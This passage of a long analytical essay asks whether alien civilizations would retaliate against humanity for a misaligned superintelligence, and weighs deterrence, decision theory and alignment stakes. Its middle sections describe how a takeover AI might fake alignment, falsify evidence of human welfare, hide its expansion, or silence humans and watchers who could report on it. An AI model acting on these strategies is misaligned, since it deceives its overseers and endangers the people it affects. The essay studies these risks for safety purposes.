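- Every member has the same fault, but only some of them cause harm, as with the drunk drivers.
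- Every member contributes to the harm, though perhaps to different degrees, as in a mob.
- The group itself is at fault in a way that cannot be divided among its members, as may happen in a large corporation.

Humanity more closely resembles the drunk drivers than the clan or the corporation. Unlike the members of a clan, the rival companies and countries racing to build superintelligence have not accepted a common fate, and unlike a corporation, humanity has no body that makes decisions for it. But the drunk drivers correspond to the developers who took the same gamble and the officials who allowed it, and most people did neither. Investors and paying users contributed a little, while some people, such as children in villages without electricity, contributed nothing.

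The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that people who openly resist what their group is doing should not be blamed for it. Juha Räikkä disagrees, because opponents of a harmful system often still support it by living in it. He might still blame an activist who campaigned against the AI but paid taxes to the government that funded it. Jan Narveson's test is whether people chose to join the group and whether they can leave. By that standard, humans have a strong excuse, because they did not choose their species and cannot leave it.

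Someone might reply that billions of people could have organised to stop the project. Virginia Held argues that even strangers can be jointly at fault if they watch an attack they could have stopped by acting together. But a few people can stop an attacker in minutes, whereas keeping the world from building a superintelligence would require rival governments to trust and inspect one another for decades. The longer and clearer the warnings had been, the less this difficulty would excuse people.

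All these arguments are between humans, and the watchers may not share the assumptions behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that blame depends on an individual's free choice as only one human tradition, associated with Immanuel Kant, alongside Aristotelian, Christian and pragmatist ones. A civilization whose members copy and merge their minds might find it absurd to ask which individual was guilty. One made up of AIs might have no concept of guilt and calculate only which response would reduce its losses. Human innocence would be irrelevant to watchers like these, although some of them would also have no interest in revenge.

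People can suffer for something even when nobody blames them for it. In *Collective Responsibility*, a reply to Feinberg, Hannah Arendt (1987) agrees that people can be liable for things they have not done but cannot be guilty of them. She says we are guilty of our ancestors' sins only metaphorically, even though "the course of events may well make us pay for them".

### Colonies, descendants and other minds

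Humanity's successors would have a better case than the makers, but some would find it harder to prove. Suppose a colony's founders left Earth a century before the AI's launch. The colonists did not build the AI, and if they live 12 light-years away, they would not hear of its launch for 12 years. Watchers who were already observing could confirm that the colony ship left first, because light from its departure would have reached them a century before light from the AI's. Watchers who started looking only after the AI alarmed them would see two groups of machines spreading from the same star, perhaps with similar engines and radio signals.

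Korhonen's remark about unselective retaliation applies most directly to colonies like this one. Korhonen expects distant colonies to make their own decisions about war, and argues that an aggressive civilization's most dangerous enemies may be its own relatives, because they compete for the same kinds of places to live and may suffer for what it does. A colony might therefore attack the AI, which would also be the clearest way to show that it was not an accomplice. This would be very risky, since the AI would probably be stronger and much closer than any watcher.

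People born after the launch cannot have caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janna Thompson thinks this is a very good reason to deny that they are responsible, but she also thinks that lasting institutions such as states can answer for what they did generations ago. Linda Radzik argues that benefiting from an old injustice is enough to make people responsible. If the AI had seized other civilizations' planets on humanity's behalf, its makers' descendants might be benefiting from the seizures. They would then have some duty to stop the taking and give back what they could, but they would be far from deserving to die for it. Someone born as the AI's captive would not have that duty.

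Human-made minds that had nothing to do with the offending AI, such as another developer's AIs or digital copies of human brains, might be in the most danger. They would be no more to blame than the colonists, but they would run on similar computers and might share some of the same design, so an outsider could easily mistake them for parts of the offender. Watchers who recognized them as separate might still attack them to prevent a second runaway AI, since any of them could look like the next one. An AI that had fought the runaway from the beginning would have the strongest claim to be spared, but the runaway could claim to have done the same, and watchers who arrived centuries later might be unable to check which claim was true.

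## Whether the prospect would restrain the AI or its makers

The watchers would not need to attack if the prospect of an attack stopped the AI from expanding, or stopped people from building it. Deterring an AI has four requirements. The AI must know what the watchers forbid, and it must believe that they exist and would act. The punishment it expects must outweigh what it would gain by breaking the rule. Obeying must also make it safer, because an AI that expects an attack either way has no reason to hold back.

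### Deterrence by silent watchers

No watcher has told Earth any rules, so an AI would have to work them out for itself. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do this better than humans. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay, questions whether very different minds would all arrive at the same norms by reasoning. It also reports early tests in which the outlook of current language models stayed centred on humans, and written principles did not easily change it.

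In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) tries to infer what alien watchers would allow from the fact that we haven't heard from any. Life has survived on Earth, so any watchers who know about it evidently tolerate it. They might still object if an AI removed humans or began rebuilding planets and stars. This is a sensible guess if such watchers exist, but Earth's survival is not evidence that they do.

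The other two requirements are easier to see with symbols. Let *p* be the chance that the watchers attack the AI if it breaks the rule, and *q* the chance that they attack even if it obeys. Let *L* be what an attack would cost the AI and *G* what it gains by breaking the rule. An AI that weighs expected results will obey only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

The threat of retaliation works best on the AIs with the least reason to expand. Suppose an AI values the Solar System at 1 and everything it could reach at 1,000, that an attack would leave it with nothing, and that staying at home is perfectly safe. Then *G* is 999 and *L* is 1,000, so the AI stays at home only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that leaving would provoke an attack. An AI with the satiable goals that Bostrom describes might value its home at 95 and everything at 100, in which case any chance of attack above 5 per cent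 would keep it at home.

Deterrence also fails if *q* is high. The power in Lane's account attacks before a superintelligence exists, however well that superintelligence would have behaved. If an AI believed it faced such a power, it would gain almost nothing by behaving well.

The same inequality applies to the makers, who have even less reason to hold back. If ten companies are racing to build a superintelligence and one drops out, the other nine will probably build it anyway, and watchers who held all of humanity liable would punish the dropout too. So *p* and *q* are nearly equal for any single company, and only an agreement that bound all ten could change that. The threat also adds little to the risks developers already accept. Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance that an AI kills everyone within a few years is unlikely to stop because of a further 1 per cent chance that aliens strike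 Earth in 2,000 years.

### Sparing humans as a cheap hedge

An AI might be willing to spare Earth even if it would never give up the Galaxy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He doesn't expect it to leave one. He compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault could easily afford but would refuse to give.

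*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* offers a reason for an AI to spare humanity even at some loss to itself. A new superintelligence would not know whether other agents exist, where they are or how they reason. If it met any, they might see or infer how it had treated its creators. If it had killed them, it could look like a ruthless maximizer, and the others might attack it or refuse to deal with it. Some might be AIs still loyal to their own makers and personally offended by the killing. Killing humanity is also irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. The argument holds even if no aliens exist, because it depends only on the AI being uncertain about them.

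If sparing Earth would take as small a share of the AI's resources as Yudkowsky estimates, it would be worthwhile for a one-in-two-billion chance of saving everything the AI had. But *p* − *q* has to be positive, and it might not be if some observers prefer a ruthless AI. The essay considers beings who run simulations and reward only the most ruthless agents in them, but argues that an AI unsure which kind of observer it faces should avoid the choice it can't undo. This reason to wait weakens as the AI learns more.

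Leaving Earth one two-billionth of the Sun's light would also reveal very little about the AI's character, just as giving away a few dollars reveals little about a billionaire's. The essay accepts this and suggests that an AI wanting to look trustworthy might treat humans far more generously than it needed to.

How far the argument persuades an AI depends partly on its decision theory, its rule for choosing under uncertainty. The essay compares three.

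| Decision theory | The rule | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Choose the action that causes the best expected outcome. | Spare humans only while this helps to bring about something the AI wants, such as avoiding retaliation. |
| Evidential | Choose the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. | Either. Sparing humans may be a sign that the AI will get on with others, and killing them a sign of a ruthlessness that survives. |
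| Functional | Choose as if you were choosing for every agent that reasons the way you do. | Spare humans, if the AI would benefit from similar restraint by AIs that reason like it. |

According to the essay, the case for sparing humans is strongest under functional decision theory and weakest under causal decision theory. The theories differ less on retaliation, because being attacked is an ordinary effect of an action, and a causal reasoner can have as much reason to avoid it as any other reasoner. The other two theories matter mainly when the AI's conduct could never affect the observers directly.

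Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues that people wrongly imagine agents that use functional decision theory to be friendly. A paperclip maximizer cooperates when cooperating produces more paperclips. Two such AIs could keep every promise to each other after both had killed their makers, because a rule for dealing with equals need not protect the weak. Extending cooperation to sparing humans requires the AI to consider that it may one day be the weak party. If it might meet something far stronger that reasons as it does, it would want that reasoning to favour sparing the weak. Chakrabarti adds that, even without aliens, an AI might want its colonies to inherit a norm against destroying one's creators, because it cannot control colonies many light-years away.

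An agent that follows functional decision theory may also refuse to give in to threats, since nobody gains by threatening someone who never yields. That policy would matter if watchers had made the threat only to change the AI's behaviour, but it wouldn't protect the AI from watchers who would attack anyway for their own safety. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts that a smart AI might ignore threats and proposes offering it a reward instead.

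In this proposal, a future humanity that has solved alignment runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. When an AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does. If it binds itself never to harm the humans on its Earth, they give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on. An AI that has just taken over cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is in one and loses one planet if it isn't. For an AI that values every planet equally, the deal is worth taking if the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

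Soares doubts that humanity's chance of solving alignment is high enough to support such rewards, and Matolcsi doubts that the chance is that low. Either way, the proposal offers the AI a known rule and a reward for following it, while silent aliens offer neither. But the rule covers only Earth, so an AI that has committed to sparing humans may still conquer the rest of the universe and leave them exposed to any retaliation.

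### Objections to the hedge

Other powers might not care what happens to humans. The essay on preserving progenitors compares humanity's standing to that of honey bees, which people have found useful but have almost never given moral consideration. It concedes that human welfare might come up between superintelligences only in the way animal welfare does between states, as when Australia objects to Japanese whaling. Still, if sparing Earth takes as few resources as Yudkowsky's figure suggests, even slight concern from a strong neighbour could be enough.

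Living humans could also be dangerous to the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from the second one. The essay on preserving progenitors adds that humans might side with a rival civilization, and acknowledges that its argument assumes keeping humans alive takes few resources. But an AI could take away people's chip factories and leave them alive, so the danger is a stronger reason to disarm humanity than to exterminate it.

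Welfare is hard to check from a distance. Humans might be "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras", a phrase the author credits to a friend. If faking is easy, the AI can kill everyone and broadcast pictures of happy people, and observers who expect this will ignore the pictures. The author admits to having no strong response, but suggests that an honest AI would want to prove its case and might welcome inspectors or leave durable records. Faking is riskier if someone may already be watching from inside the Solar System. Chakrabarti also notes that aliens may have picked up decades of human radio signals, so they would know there had once been people to ask about.

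The last way around the argument is for AIs to read one another's minds. The author quotes a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superintelligences might inspect each other directly, redesign themselves to be easy to verify, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. They would then not need to judge a stranger by how it had treated its makers. The author replies that opening your mind to a stranger reveals your weaknesses, that a more advanced AI might fake what it shows, and that preserved creators would be a safer signal because they are visible from outside and hard to counterfeit. This reply conflicts with the author's admission that the creators' welfare may be easy to fake. It is also weaker when an established power can demand an inspection while refusing one itself.

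Even if all of this works, the AI has promised only to keep humans alive, which could mean letting them flourish or holding them at bare subsistence with no say in their future. The author calls the prospect a "conditional and temporary reprieve" and grants that, on views that give most weight to suffering, a very long and miserable survival might be worse than a quick end.

### Broadcasting a warning

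Some writers have addressed the AI directly to try to make it take these reasons seriously. *Message to Any Future AI* and *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller 2023) are online, where a future AI might read their arguments for sparing humanity. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, and Turchin later proposed a message to the aliens as well, in *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, published on 12 November 2025.

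The broadcast would warn any listeners that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and advise them not to run or build anything described in a message from Earth until they had somehow checked who was in charge there. Miller and Turchin hope this would stop the AI from spreading at the speed of light by sending code, so that seizing Earth would gain it less and it might accept less risk to do so. They also hope that listeners would learn to favour AIs that treat their creators well, with humans promising to apply the same rule to any AI the listeners built, and that any watchers already near Earth might be more lenient towards people who had tried to warn others.

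A reply in the comments gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away. A radio warning would take 2.5 million years to get there, and a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would take about 2.78 million years. If the two left Earth at about the same time, the Andromedans would have roughly 280,000 years to prepare. If the ship travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, they would have about 25,000 years.

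The warning would be only partly responsible for this lead, because light from the AI's engineering works would also reach Andromeda ahead of the ships. If the AI built anything conspicuous before it left, an alert civilization would get much the same notice without a message. The warning would make a real difference to listeners who would otherwise have run the AI's code, or who saw something strange happening around the Sun and did not know it was dangerous.

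Several commenters doubt that anyone could hear the message. One asks how much energy a broadcast in all directions would take, and whether even a twin of our civilization at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, could receive it. Another asks whether listeners in Andromeda would need an antenna the size of a solar system. A rough calculation suggests that a focused beam would be easier to receive than the commenters suppose. Before the Arecibo telescope collapsed in 2020, its radar was so tightly focused that its signal within the beam was as strong as one from a transmitter broadcasting 20 trillion watts in all directions. Under ideal conditions, a dish less than a metre wide at Proxima could receive such a signal at one bit per second. In Andromeda it would take a dish about 350 kilometres across, which is much smaller than a solar system. By then the beam would be about 1,500 light-years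 wide and cover a great many stars. Sending an equally strong signal in all directions would take 20 trillion watts, roughly as much power as all of humanity uses.

Timing is a worse problem than signal strength. Miller and Turchin suggest using existing transmitters when they are idle. A message sent for one day passes each star in one day, and any listeners there will miss it unless they are pointing a large dish at the Sun on the right frequency that day. They would also have to understand it. Miller and Turchin mention CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be readable by anyone who has physics and computers. A commenter asks whether anyone has tested it on physicists who have never seen it.

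There may be almost no aliens who need a warning, since civilizations at humanity's stage are probably rare and older ones should already know about dangerous AI. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* ask why nearby aliens wouldn't know what was happening on Earth. The reply is that nearby aliens cannot yet know how reckless humans will be, and that other aliens may be far away and not very advanced.

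The broadcast could also expose humanity. Miller and Turchin think that any society able to harm Earth has almost certainly noticed life here already, because the atmosphere has shown signs of it for hundreds of millions of years. But a planet with oxygen is much less urgent than a planet about to build a superintelligence. If some power is waiting for the threshold that Lane describes, it would learn from the broadcast that humans are nearly there. One commenter raises the opposite danger, that listeners who had never thought of building an artificial mind would get the idea from the warning and overtake humanity.

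A defender of the plan replies that its main purpose is to influence the AI on Earth. The defender compares it to a person shouting through an open window that a man called Jack is in the room and about to kill them. The person doesn't know whether any police are outside, but neither does Jack. This comparison makes the plan look slightly stronger than it is, because Jack knows that police exist, while the AI wouldn't know whether there was anyone to receive the signal. A superintelligence could calculate how faint the signal was, estimate how likely anyone was to hear it, and change its plans only as much as that small chance justified.

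Miller and Turchin also hope that uncertainty will slow the AI down. If the message went to Andromeda, the AI would have to wait five million years for the round trip before it could conclude from the silence that nobody there had heard. But the AI could act without waiting for proof, and in Olson's account, the longer it waits, the more matter the universe's expansion carries out of its reach.

The broadcast might have more effect on people than on the AI. Miller and Turchin think it would make the danger concrete, since a society that warns other civilizations about its own inventions is admitting that they could be dangerous. They concede that it could also make AI safety advocates look strange. One commenter wanted to poll the public, astronomers, congressional staff and NASA employees first.

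### Hurrying, hiding and striking first

Fear of punishment can also make an AI more dangerous. A commenter on the essay about warning aliens doubts that the signal would slow an expanding AI and thinks it might "make it hurry up". Once the warning is sent, each year the AI waits gives others another year to prepare. If its ships leave with the warning and travel at 90 per cent of light speed, they reach a neighbour 100 light-years away 11 years after the warning does. If they leave 50 years later, the neighbour has 61 years to prepare. The same delay hardly matters for Andromeda, which would have about 280,000 years' warning anyway.

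The AI would also have reason to spread quickly, since one attack could destroy it only while all its machinery is in the Solar System. If it expects watchers to respond but thinks they are far away, leaving sooner can make it safer.

An AI could also hide its expansion. A rule against visible expansion encourages it to send small, dark probes first and to delay large construction until they are well spread out. Similarly, the AI gains by appearing kind to humans, and being kind helps it only incidentally. One reply to the warning essay argues that exposing an AI in advance as possibly misaligned has an advantage, because the AI would have to work harder at pretending to be aligned. The pretence might make it behave well for a time, but it would also make the AI harder for people to catch, and it would end once nobody could punish the AI.

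An AI that thinks the watchers are within reach might attack them first. It could search the Solar System for their probes and disable any it found, or destroy young civilizations nearby before they became threats. It could also attack humans early on for the same reason. A commenter suggests that the broadcast should ask aliens for help as well as warn them, but people who can call for help can also report on the AI, so an AI that fears retaliation has a motive to silence them.

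Whether fear restrains the AI or speeds up its expansion therefore depends on what it believes about any civilizations watching it. It is most likely to hold back if it thinks they are close, much stronger than it is, and willing to leave it alone if it shows restraint. If it thinks they are distant and will attack whatever it does, it should rush. The AI could not work out which of these is true from a vague warning that someone might object.

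### AIs that think about aliens

All of this assumes an AI that thinks hard about what powerful aliens might want, and some alignment researchers have argued that nobody should build one. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns against letting an AI model alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences, unless its designers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, the AI might have to simulate one, and the simulated mind might manage to take over the machine running it. The AI might also predict that an alien paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI started making paperclips, and give in to the blackmail. Or it might create conscious beings inside its model of an alien civilization and then make them suffer or delete them.

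A distant superintelligence might also gain control of an AI without breaking into it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, describes one that simulates many copies of an AI like the one on Earth, so that the real AI cannot tell whether it is one of the copies. If the AI's goals refer to whoever is causing its inputs, such as the programmers typing at their keyboards, it may conclude that the cause is probably the alien simulator and start serving the simulator instead. Matolcsi's proposal relies on the same uncertainty to protect humanity, but an AI that would spare people because it might be in a friendly simulation could also obey a hostile simulator for the same reason.

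Arbital advises designing the first AIs not to think about aliens at all, since no known task requires it, except perhaps those of an AI meant to act in the world on its own judgment. This would be difficult, because any sufficiently capable AI that wondered about the Fermi question would start thinking about aliens by itself.

In the comments on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the worry about simulated superintelligences "really unconcerning". He argues that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so the risk depends on whether it judges its own weaknesses accurately, a problem designers have to solve anyway. He adds that concerns that seem crazy need unusually good support, or researchers will dismiss the reasonable ones too. Yudkowsky replies that the danger is greatest for an AI whose designers have deliberately limited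 what it will do with its abilities, because a hostile mind simulated inside it would be smaller but would have no such limits.

The letters to future AIs and the proposed broadcast do the opposite of what Arbital advises, because they put arguments about aliens where an AI will read them. Miller and Turchin expect their message to end up in training data and count that as a benefit. If a designer followed Arbital's advice successfully, aliens could not deter the resulting AI, because it would never consider what they might do. That would hardly matter if the AI was aligned and its owners kept it at home. A misaligned AI would probably remove the restriction once it was free to change itself, but by then it might already have sent out its first probes.

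## How much the threat adds to the stakes of alignment

If fear of watchers does not keep a misaligned AI at home, the watchers might still stop it after it leaves. According to the backstop argument, this is reassuring. If established powers can see an AI expanding from Earth, object to it, and are able to stop it, the AI will take over much less of the universe than it would if nobody else were there. Losing control of the AI would still be a disaster, but the damage would be mostly local.

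The retaliation argument needs nearly the same premises as the backstop argument, since both require watchers who exist, take offence, and are willing and able to respond. They differ in what the response does to Earth. Anyone who finds retaliation likely therefore has little reason to dismiss the backstop, but taking comfort in it still means considering whether the response would harm Earth.

Both arguments can be true of a single event. If a watchers' probe in the Solar System saw an AI take over Earth's factories and start building launchers, it might burn the planet's whole surface before the first launch. That would keep every other inhabited world safe but kill everyone on Earth.

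| | Other worlds are protected | Other worlds are not protected |
|---|---|---|
| **Earth survives the response** | Nearby watchers disable the AI's computers before it launches anything. | Distant watchers block the AI on their own side, and it spreads everywhere else. |
| **The response ruins Earth** | Nearby watchers destroy the AI and everything around it. | A beam from 1,000 light-years away burns Earth long after the AI has left. |

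A civilization elsewhere has a stake only in whether the AI reaches it, not in whether Earth survives. The stakes of alignment for humanity and for everyone else therefore need separate estimates.

### What humans have left to lose

Some made-up numbers can illustrate how much the threat of retaliation matters to humans. Suppose a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and a future without humans is worth 0. Suppose also that humans have a 20 per cent chance of surviving a misaligned AI, and that the future is worth 0.3 if they do. The expected value of misalignment is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so without any threat of retaliation, the stakes of alignment are 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

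We now add a 5 per cent chance that watchers exist and a 50 per cent chance that any watchers would hit Earth after an AI expands from it. The chance of a strike is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. We assume that a strike destroys whatever value the human future still had.

| | Value if aligned | Value if misaligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watchers | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Either AI would expand | 0.975 | 0.0585 | 0.9165 |
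| Only a misaligned AI would expand | 1 | 0.0585 | 0.9415 |

Retaliation lowers the value of the aligned future by 0.025 but the misaligned one by only 0.0015, because in the misaligned future people have already lost most of what they could lose by the time the watchers strike. The threat therefore makes alignment slightly less important if both aligned and misaligned AIs would expand. If an aligned AI would hold back, the threat makes alignment more important, but by less than 0.2 per cent.

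Raising the chance of a strike doesn't widen the gap in value between aligned and misaligned AI by much. Even certain retaliation against a misaligned AI could destroy only the remaining 0.06, so the gap could never exceed 1. The result depends much more on how well humans would fare under a misaligned AI. If they had an 80 per cent chance of surviving in a future worth 0.5, misalignment would be worth 0.4, and certain retaliation would widen the gap from 0.6 to 1. The threat therefore matters most to people who expect a misaligned AI to treat humans fairly well, for instance to impress aliens.

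The model probably exaggerates the danger to an aligned civilization. By the time a strike arrived from 1,000 light-years away, humanity's successors could be living around thousands of stars. If the strike destroyed only a tenth of what they had, the aligned future would lose 0.0025. In the case where either AI would expand, the gap would then be 0.939, almost the same as without watchers.

By the same arithmetic, a rescue would matter more than an equally likely retaliation. Suppose that instead of a 2.5 per cent chance of a strike, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that watchers disable the misaligned AI in time and leave humans with a future worth 0.5. Misalignment is then worth 0.071 instead of 0.06, a gain more than seven times the 0.0015 that humans lose from retaliation. Once a misaligned AI has taken over, an intervention helps humans on average if it has more than a 12 per cent chance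 of being a rescue, even if it otherwise kills everyone. But the rescuers would have to arrive while people were still alive, so they would almost certainly have to be nearby already.

Miller and Turchin describe how aliens might rescue humanity without being nearby. They think humans should normally avoid alien signals, but they make an exception for people who expect to build a paperclip maximizer anyway. Drawing on Paul Christiano, they reason that an alien message might contain an AI. Running it might be the only way to save humans if the aliens had succeeded at alignment, and would doom only humans who were already doomed if they had failed. This reasoning holds only if humans are nearly sure to fail by themselves, and it requires an alien message, which nobody has found.

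### A strike before anyone knows how the AI turns out

A preventive strike is much worse for humans than retaliation, because it can destroy a world that would have turned out well. Suppose humans have an even chance of aligning their first superintelligence, and their future is worth 1 if they succeed and 0.06 if they fail. Just before they build it, the expected value of their future is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53. A strike then would destroy nearly nine times as much value as a strike after a misaligned AI has taken over.

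A 2.5 per cent chance of a preventive strike therefore has an expected loss of about 0.013. If watchers retaliated only against misaligned AIs, the same chance of retaliation would have an expected loss of 0.00075, because it would matter in only half of the possible futures and there would be little left to lose in those. The expected loss from the preventive strike is almost 18 times as large.

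The threat's effect on the stakes of alignment depends on what triggers the strike. The power in Lane's account attacks any civilization that is close to superintelligence and has become too dangerous to keep. This policy removes the same fraction of good and bad futures, so the gap between them shrinks to 0.9165. Holding back afterwards gains nothing.

Other powers might strike only civilizations that look careless. Suppose that careful development raises the chance of alignment from 50 to 60 per cent and also removes the 2.5 per cent chance of a strike. The better odds of alignment are worth 0.094, and avoiding the strike adds 0.013, which makes careful development about 14 per cent more valuable. This effect is far bigger than that of retaliation, but it requires watchers who can tell careful AI developers from careless ones, and watchers 100 light-years away would be judging people who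 had died long ago.

### What everyone else has to lose

The numbers so far leave out everyone but humans. Miller and Turchin think letting a misaligned AI expand could be trillions of times worse, morally, than the worst thing humanity has done, because the AI might destroy every living world in its region.

Maxime Riché makes a more careful estimate in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* (2025) by asking what would happen to the stars if nothing from Earth ever claimed them. Riché's best guess is that other civilizations would eventually take 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. Riché also guesses, more speculatively, that they would get at least 90 per cent as much value from each unit. If both guesses are right, other civilizations would create about 75 per cent of the value that a spacefaring humanity would have created, and human extinction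 would lose only the remaining quarter. A misaligned AI that spread would be worse than extinction, because it would also take the resources that other civilizations would have used well.

Let *S* be the chance that a civilization or AI from Earth spreads through space, and *A* the chance that it is aligned if it does. Others produce *C* if nothing from Earth spreads. Riché's model gives the total value as

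*S* × *A* + (1 − *S*) × *C*, with *C* = 0.75 × *A*

Preventing a disaster such as a nuclear war or a pandemic raises *S*, and each unit of increase is worth *A* − *C*, or 0.25*A*. Keeping a misaligned AI from leaving Earth lowers *S* without changing the good outcomes, and each unit of decrease is worth *C*, or 0.75*A*. In this model, keeping a misaligned AI on Earth does three times as much good per unit change in *S* as preventing such a disaster. Keeping it there would do no good if there were no one else to use the stars.

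The 84 per cent figure depends on a disputed way of making decisions, in which people choose as if they also controlled what their exact copies do elsewhere in a very large universe. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes two philosophers who disagree about whether aliens would settle the solar systems humans would have settled. William MacAskill thinks one could reasonably give this a 90 per cent chance. If aliens would settle them, preventing human extinction would change how those systems are used, but not whether anyone uses them. Toby Ord replies that humans are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe they can affect.

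They would also need to know whether aliens would use the stars well. Brian Tomasik suspects that a random species would be less compassionate than humans, partly because people who ask the question already value compassion unusually highly. Anthony DiGiovanni cites genocide and factory farming as reasons not to think too well of humans.

Nate Soares sees much larger differences between these futures than Riché does. He guesses that the future an evolved alien species would choose is a good deal better than an empty universe, and that about two thirds of advanced species avoid destroying themselves with misaligned AI. But he expects a future guided by aliens' considered wishes to be far less valuable than one guided by humans', and a future guided by a misaligned AI to be far less valuable still. Evolved animals often have relatives to care for and partners to cooperate with, so aliens may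 share some human values. Training an AI involves different pressures, and Soares expects the resulting AI to fill space with something pointless. He stresses that his numbers are off the cuff.

According to Soares's ranking, alien powers that stop a misaligned AI save something worth having, but they can't replace what humans would have made. If aliens got 1 per cent as much value from a galaxy as humans would, saving every galaxy for aliens would recover 1 per cent of the loss. If they got 90 per cent as much, which is Riché's figure, it would recover nearly all of it. People who are reassured by the prospect of aliens stopping the AI are relying on a figure close to Riché's.

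Anyone who relies on an alien power to contain the AI is also assuming that such a power exists. Suppose young civilizations are common, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that a power strong enough to contain the AI is close enough to do so. Even flawless containment would then reduce the expected harm to those civilizations by only 5 per cent. The possibility of containment therefore makes a large difference only to someone who is already fairly confident that such a power exists.

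### Watchers who might prefer a failure

The backstop argument also assumes that established powers would rather deal with an aligned AI than a misaligned one. Bostrom points out that this depends on whether alignment failures produce competing goals or the same goal that most of the cosmic host already has. If the host were made up of paperclip maximizers, it would see another one as an ally, and it would see an aligned AI that set planets aside for people as wasting metal that could be made into paperclips.

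A new AI can have a goal worded the same as the host's and still not want what the host wants. Bostrom imagines a host whose members each want high reward for themselves. They would have no use for a new AI that wanted high reward for *itself*, and would prefer one that wanted *them* to have it. Paperclip maximizers don't have this problem because they don't care who makes the paperclips.

Bostrom considers another argument that humans need not worry about the host's preferences, but he thinks it is very shaky. If the host's members all came from civilizations like ours, then whatever AI humans build would come from the same kind of chance process that produced them, which they might accept as fair. However, the host may include members with quite different origins, and its norms may reflect who has the most power instead of counting every member equally.

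If watchers struck only aligned AIs that expanded, the aligned future in the earlier model would be worth 0.975, the misaligned one would still be worth 0.06, and the gap would fall to 0.915. This case seems less likely than its opposite. Builders on different planets would train their AIs on different tasks and data, so it is hard to see why their AIs would all fail in the same way, though Bostrom notes that nobody understands the process well enough to rule it out.

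### What restraint costs

An aligned AI that stays home avoids the 2.5 per cent chance of retaliation. In the model, staying home is worthwhile only if it gives up less than 2.5 per cent of the future's value.

On some ethical views, staying home gives up almost everything. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and concludes that nearly all the expected value of a future with humans, good or bad, comes from settling space. Even people with much more modest ambitions might refuse to stay home. Someone who valued the Solar System at 95 and the whole reachable universe at 100 would lose 5 per cent by staying, which is twice the expected loss from a strike. A partial expansion could do better. If settling one galaxy preserved 99 per cent of the value and halved the danger, it would give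 up 1 per cent of the value and reduce the expected loss from a strike by 1.25 per cent.

Delaying expansion loses much less than never expanding. Wim Naudé's *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2003 estimate by Bostrom that every century of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives. That is a tiny share of the lives possible over billions of years, and Bostrom now remarks that a century more or less is negligible on an astronomical timescale. An aligned civilization could spend thousands of years looking for neighbours before launching anything and lose very little of this potential.

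However, a civilization that waits to expand until it sees a rival may start too late. In Olson's model of a latecomer that sets out on seeing its rival, the rival's distance has surprisingly little effect on the latecomer's final volume. Over a wide range of ship speeds, that volume differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside the local supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away. Faster ships can even hurt the latecomer, because the rival has them too and has been using them for longer.

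Two rivals constrain a latecomer more than one does. If both are 3 billion light-years away and appear at right angles in the sky, the latecomer is "trapped" once everyone can travel faster than about 76 per cent of light speed, because it eventually runs into one of them whichever way it expands. A civilization that held back even after seeing them would keep only what it already occupied, and would have to rely on defence being as easy as Millidge thinks.

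Restraint also has a political downside, because somebody has to enforce it. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects humans to build a strong world government over the next few centuries to manage problems such as economic competition, population growth and the drift of values between generations. Independent colonies would threaten its ability to manage these problems, since they could write their own rules, outgrow the home world and compete with it. Colonies light-years away would be almost impossible to control, so the government might ban settlement beyond a manageable distance.

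A single group that escapes and keeps expanding can undo a ban like this, and the risk grows with the number of colonies and the distance between them. If 1,000 settlements each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of producing a successful breakaway, the chance of at least one over a century is about 63 per cent. A commenter on Hanson's essay points out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, and asks what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever.

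Advanced AI might make such control possible. Bostrom worries that censorship, sentiment analysis and lie detection could let a ruling group suppress dissent more effectively than ever before, perhaps permanently. An aligned superintelligence might enforce restraint more gently, by giving people little reason to leave or declining to help them go. But if the restraint must last for millions of years, the world must also trust whoever controls its enforcement for that long. A government that locked in bad values while keeping everyone at home could easily lose more than 2.5 per cent of the future's value.

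### The case for building AI faster

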